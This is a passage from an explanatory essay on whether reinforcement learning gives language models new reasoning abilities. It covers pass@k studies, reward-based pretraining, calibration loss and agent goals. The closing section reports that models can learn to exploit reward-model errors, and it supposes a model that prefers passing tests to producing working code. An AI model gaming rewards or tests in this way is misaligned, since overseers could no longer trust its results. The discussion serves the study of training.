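If rewards provide so few bits, they may only select among abilities the base model already has. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt solves it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 16 percent. With 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and solves the second 92 percent of the time, so it averages 96 percent, while the trained model averages 50 percent.

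*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Distillation, in which a model imitates the reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

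Later experiments on mathematics had mostly similar results. In *What Broke & Why*, reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reward training. Before that training, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts. However, longer training modestly improved reasoning.

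Selection is more than a preference for the base model's most probable answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. They let a base model write the solutions, but inserted the reward-trained version's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4 percent of positions.

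| Who writes the solution | Correct on one attempt, % |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with its own most probable token at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3 |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Power sampling, which makes the base model favor its own most probable solutions, brought no consistent gain on these problems. Reward training thus seems to change a few decisions that redirect everything after them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this by showing that a small adapter, trained to imitate a reward-trained model on only 100 problems, matched that model's accuracy on two benchmarks. The base model can carry out the rest of the solution but would not reliably make those decisions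 by itself, and making them reliably is also an ability in the ordinary sense of the word.

The strongest counterevidence comes from agents. Zhai and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that require chained searches, with up to five searches per attempt. The original chat model solved 77 of the questions at least once, the reward-trained model 81, and the imitation-trained model 73. The two trained models used the same 200 training problems, so the difference between them must come from the kind of training.

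The reward-trained model gained only five questions over the original and lost one, which could easily happen by chance. Its lead over the imitation-trained model, nine questions to one, is more convincing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that imitation can narrow an agent's abilities than that reward widens them. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent, which did better in two attempts than its original model did in sixteen. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen may be too few to show whether reward widened the agent's abilities.

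The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), giving rewards directly to an unfinished base model improved its results with both 1 and 32 attempts. When the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same problems, rewards improved only its reliability. The paper's explanation is that the model had already learned from imitation what it could otherwise have discovered. This explanation cannot be complete, because Yue and colleagues also gave rewards directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found a crossover.

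Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would produce any given proof, as would random typing. A solution that takes ten unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of one in ten billion. With a β of 0.05, the formula for the optimum would raise this to nearly 5 percent, but training would need about ten billion attempts to produce the first success. Developers avoid this by starting with easier problems, or by adding similar examples in midtraining so that some attempts succeed. AlphaGo Zero found new strategies partly because it played against itself, so it always faced an opponent of about equal strength and won about half its games.

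On the published evidence, reward training in mathematics mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. There are signs that it also gives new abilities to agents working on long tasks, but the experiments are small, and none used as much reward training as the largest commercial models receive.

### Reward during pretraining

Rewarding a model for correct answers requires a way to check them, and in ordinary text each prediction can be checked against the next word. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a model reason before predicting the next token, then gave it a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if not. They trained it on solutions to competition problems and skipped tokens that a small model could easily predict. The original model, answering without reasoning, correctly predicted 41.6 percent of the easiest group of test tokens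 and 20.4 percent of the hardest. The trained model, which reasoned first, correctly predicted 45.1 and 23.8 percent.

This changes the objective. If the next word is "examples" 60 percent of the time and "steps" 40 percent, the model gets the most reward by always predicting "examples". Log-loss would instead reward it for giving both words their true probabilities, which a compressor needs. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the model may write thousands of tokens to predict one. Dong and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so their results do not show what the method would do for a base model.

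Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, make that criticism and use a reward that preserves the link to compression:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

The reward is the log-probability of the true token after the model has written out a thought, minus the log-probability assigned by a slowly updated copy of the network that predicts without the thought. A thought that raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/2 receives a reward of 2 bits. On average, the reward equals the reduction in log-loss. This is also a real reduction in code length, because the receiver of a compressed text could generate the same thought from the same random seed, so the sender would not have to transmit it.

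They tested RLP on a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Extra training | Before post-training | After the same post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

The comparison somewhat overstates RLP's advantage. In mathematics, RLP beat further next-token training by only about a point, 31.7 to 30.8. Much of its overall lead came from the science and general-knowledge tests, and further next-token training made the model worse on several of these. But RLP still led after post-training, which suggests that its benefit was not just temporary.

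Both methods reward a model for prediction, and Sutton had denied that ordinary pretraining does this. They still do not give the model a preference about the world, because the text is fixed in advance.

### What prediction loses

Rewards can make a model's probabilities less accurate even when training works exactly as intended. Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question with "yes" 70 percent of the time, and "yes" is right 70 percent of the time. The model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Now give a reward of 1 for each correct answer, with β at 0.1. Since the model cannot tell the questions apart, "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. The optimum is

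P("yes") = 0.7 × e⁷ / (0.7 × e⁷ + 0.3 × e³) = 0.992

The new model almost always picks the better answer, so it is right 70 percent of the time instead of 58. But it now gives a probability of 99 percent to an answer that is right 70 percent of the time, so its average log-loss in predicting the correct answer has risen from 0.88 to 2.11 bits.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports this effect on part of the MMLU exam benchmark. The average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. This shows that post-training can widen the gap, but one model from 2023 doesn't establish how large the effect is in current models. A system can also state its confidence in words, which developers can train separately from the token probabilities.

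Variety also declines after reward training. Among 16 solutions to the same problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the reward-trained one. The accuracy of the model's top choice for the next token may decline much less. Dong and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B predicted 41.9 percent of the easiest test tokens correctly, and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted 41.6 percent. However, that version had not gone through reward training, and top-choice accuracy doesn't measure how well the other probabilities fit.

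### Present agents and where their goals come from

METR, a research organization, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take skilled people. Ord cites its result for OpenAI's o3, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure for the best agents is unknown. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear standard of success, and such tasks are also the easiest to reward in training.

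Agents do much worse at things that nobody scored. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug, and when told about that one, it brings back the first. He suggests that reward training might make models "a little too single-minded", or that developers might choose training tasks that resemble public tests because they want good results when they release a model. Patel finds it odd that models can excel in programming contests and still leave obvious bugs throughout a project.

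Both observations suggest that what an agent reliably pursues depends heavily on what its developers rewarded. Much of the agent's behavior still comes from the base model. Zhai and colleagues found that reward training shifted their agent toward strategies it already used some of the time, and that it improved mainly in how it used the search results rather than in what it searched for. An agent's goals may therefore have several sources: pretraining provides the possible strategies, rewards make some of them much more common, and the user's prompt supplies the particular task.

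An agent's success at a task does not show which goal it has, if it has one. If a program rewards code for passing tests, a model that prefers working code, a model that prefers passed tests, and a model with only habits that usually lead to both will get the same reward, but they would behave differently when the tests are faulty. Korbak and colleagues note that language models can learn to exploit the errors of a reward model, producing answers that score well but that people would not want. Training clearly strengthened whatever earned the score in those cases, but this does not prove that the network represents the score as something to pursue, because habits that happened to score well would have grown stronger in the same way.

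Pretraining may also supply some preferences. Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions act as a kind of value function that evolution built into people. He thought a model could get something similar from pretraining, but said this was "not 100% obvious".
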